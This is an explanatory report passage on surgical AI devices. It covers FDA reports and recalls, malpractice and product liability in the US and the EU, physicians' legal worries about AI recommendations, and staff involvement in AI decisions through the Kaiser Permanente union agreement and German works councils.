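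AI devices other than TruDi have also had reported problems. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. It also cited research linking 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. Even without proof that AI caused each fault, these findings suggest that hospitals should watch new products especially closely in their first year.

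### Who may be liable

Congdon describes liability for surgical AI as unresolved and cites the TruDi recall as an example. Courts have had little chance to decide how much weight AI advice should carry, but existing law still applies. The surgeon also moves the instruments when using TruDi, so the system is not autonomous.

In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the surgeon fell short of what a reasonably careful surgeon would have done, and that this caused the injury. Whether the surgeon followed AI advice doesn't by itself decide whether the surgeon was negligent. If an overlay wrongly colors the main bile duct green, as safe to cut, the surgeon may still be liable for cutting it if the visible anatomy should have raised doubts. If the surgeon cuts tissue that the overlay correctly colored red, as dangerous, a recording of the warning could help the patient's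 case, though the surgeon might reply that the software often marked harmless tissue red. If overlays became standard practice, ignoring one would be harder to defend.

The patient may also sue the manufacturer over a defective design or inadequate warnings, or the hospital over poor training or maintenance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many such claims against makers of high-risk devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest review. However, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) generally allows such claims for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, as most AI devices were.

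In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people will have to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. National law still governs a surgeon's negligence. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

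Uncertainty about the law can change how doctors use a tool. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. One participant said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." The physicians were used to safety warnings in electronic records, where a click documents that they have considered a risk. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would have the same legal effect. They also worried that a lawyer could use feedback they gave the tool against them.

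A doctor who fears creating evidence may keep quiet about mistakes that developers rely on users to report. That fear also conflicts with bowel surgery patients' wish for a record of why a surgeon overrode a prediction. Mansi and colleagues studied physicians' beliefs about an imaginary tool outside surgery, so their findings don't show how a court would treat an overlay. But they do suggest that before anyone uses a system, a hospital should explain what the system records, who can see the record and whether feedback becomes part of the patient's file.

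Nurses need the same explanation. Wells and Park (2026) report in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. Their detailed cases cover scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, but a circulating nurse who has to restart a failed overlay during an operation could be just as unsure who is responsible.

### Agreements that give staff a voice

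The best-documented workplace agreement is at Kaiser Permanente, which has more than 240,000 employees. It negotiated terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees, including nurses and technicians. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced the ratification of 52 contracts in April 2026.

For *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks on AI, which took more than 150 hours. The main dispute was over what "early involvement" meant. The unions wanted to take part from the moment someone defined a problem and considered AI as a solution. Managers doubted this was feasible because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organization made their own technology decisions.

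In August 2025, negotiators for Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed on *AI and Technology* (2025), which creates a task force with five members from each side. It also expands the role of unit-based teams, in which frontline staff and managers from the same department, often with doctors, look for ways to improve their work. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of these teams. The table compares these terms with a stronger right in Germany's Works Constitution Act.

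| Arrangement | What staff get | What the employer must do | Where it could reach the operating room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser task force | Half the seats | Share plans and discuss them, but not follow the recommendations | Projects in at least two Kaiser markets, and other large ones that both sides agree to review |
| Kaiser unit-based teams | A route for proposing ideas | Provide training and support | Surgical departments with a team |
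| Kaiser notice clause | Notice to the union | Disclose new AI that monitors productivity or performance | Recorders or software that evaluate staff |
| German works council | A vote on monitoring technology | Reach agreement or go to a conciliation committee | Cameras and software that can monitor staff |

Kaiser's agreement doesn't mention operating rooms, but its general terms can apply there. The task force's scope would include a plan to introduce an overlay in two markets, but normally not a trial at a single hospital, which a local contract might cover. If Kaiser failed to disclose monitoring software, the union could dispute this only under the local contract, so the union's power to challenge Kaiser could vary by location.

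The agreement is also weaker than Kochan and colleagues' summary of it suggests. They write that the task force will include leaders with direct authority over technology spending, but the agreed text only states an intention to include senior leaders and executives with experience in technology. Later in the summary, they list finding members who make these spending decisions as remaining work. Kochan had also presented a plan for worker involvement to both sides before the talks, so the study is not a fully independent assessment.

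German works councils have more power because an employer can't simply override their objection to monitoring technology. Courts have applied this rule to equipment that is capable of monitoring employees, even if the employer has another purpose. It could cover a recorder in the operating room, and possibly the overhead cameras in the German headset project. But the rule concerns monitoring, so a council couldn't use it to reject an overlay just because its colors were confusing. Public hospitals have staff councils under separate laws.

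*The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at HCA and Mayo Clinic also help shape AI investments and tool design. That could give them more practical influence than a seat on a task force, especially if they join before the hospital chooses a product. But staff have a right to be involved only where a contract or law grants it.

Surgeons don't necessarily have a stronger collective voice than nurses. Congdon quotes a 2026 article in *JAMA* that calls surgeons' role in governing these tools "scattered" and notes that many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators, while technology companies and hospital administrators are always present. An individual surgeon may be able to refuse an overlay during an operation but have no say in buying it.

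The dispute at Kaiser over early involvement matters for the same reason. If the task force first hears about an overlay when Kaiser is ready to introduce it, nurses can still improve the training and the position of the screen. They would have to hear about the overlay before Kaiser buys it to argue that a short pause before cutting might work just as well.
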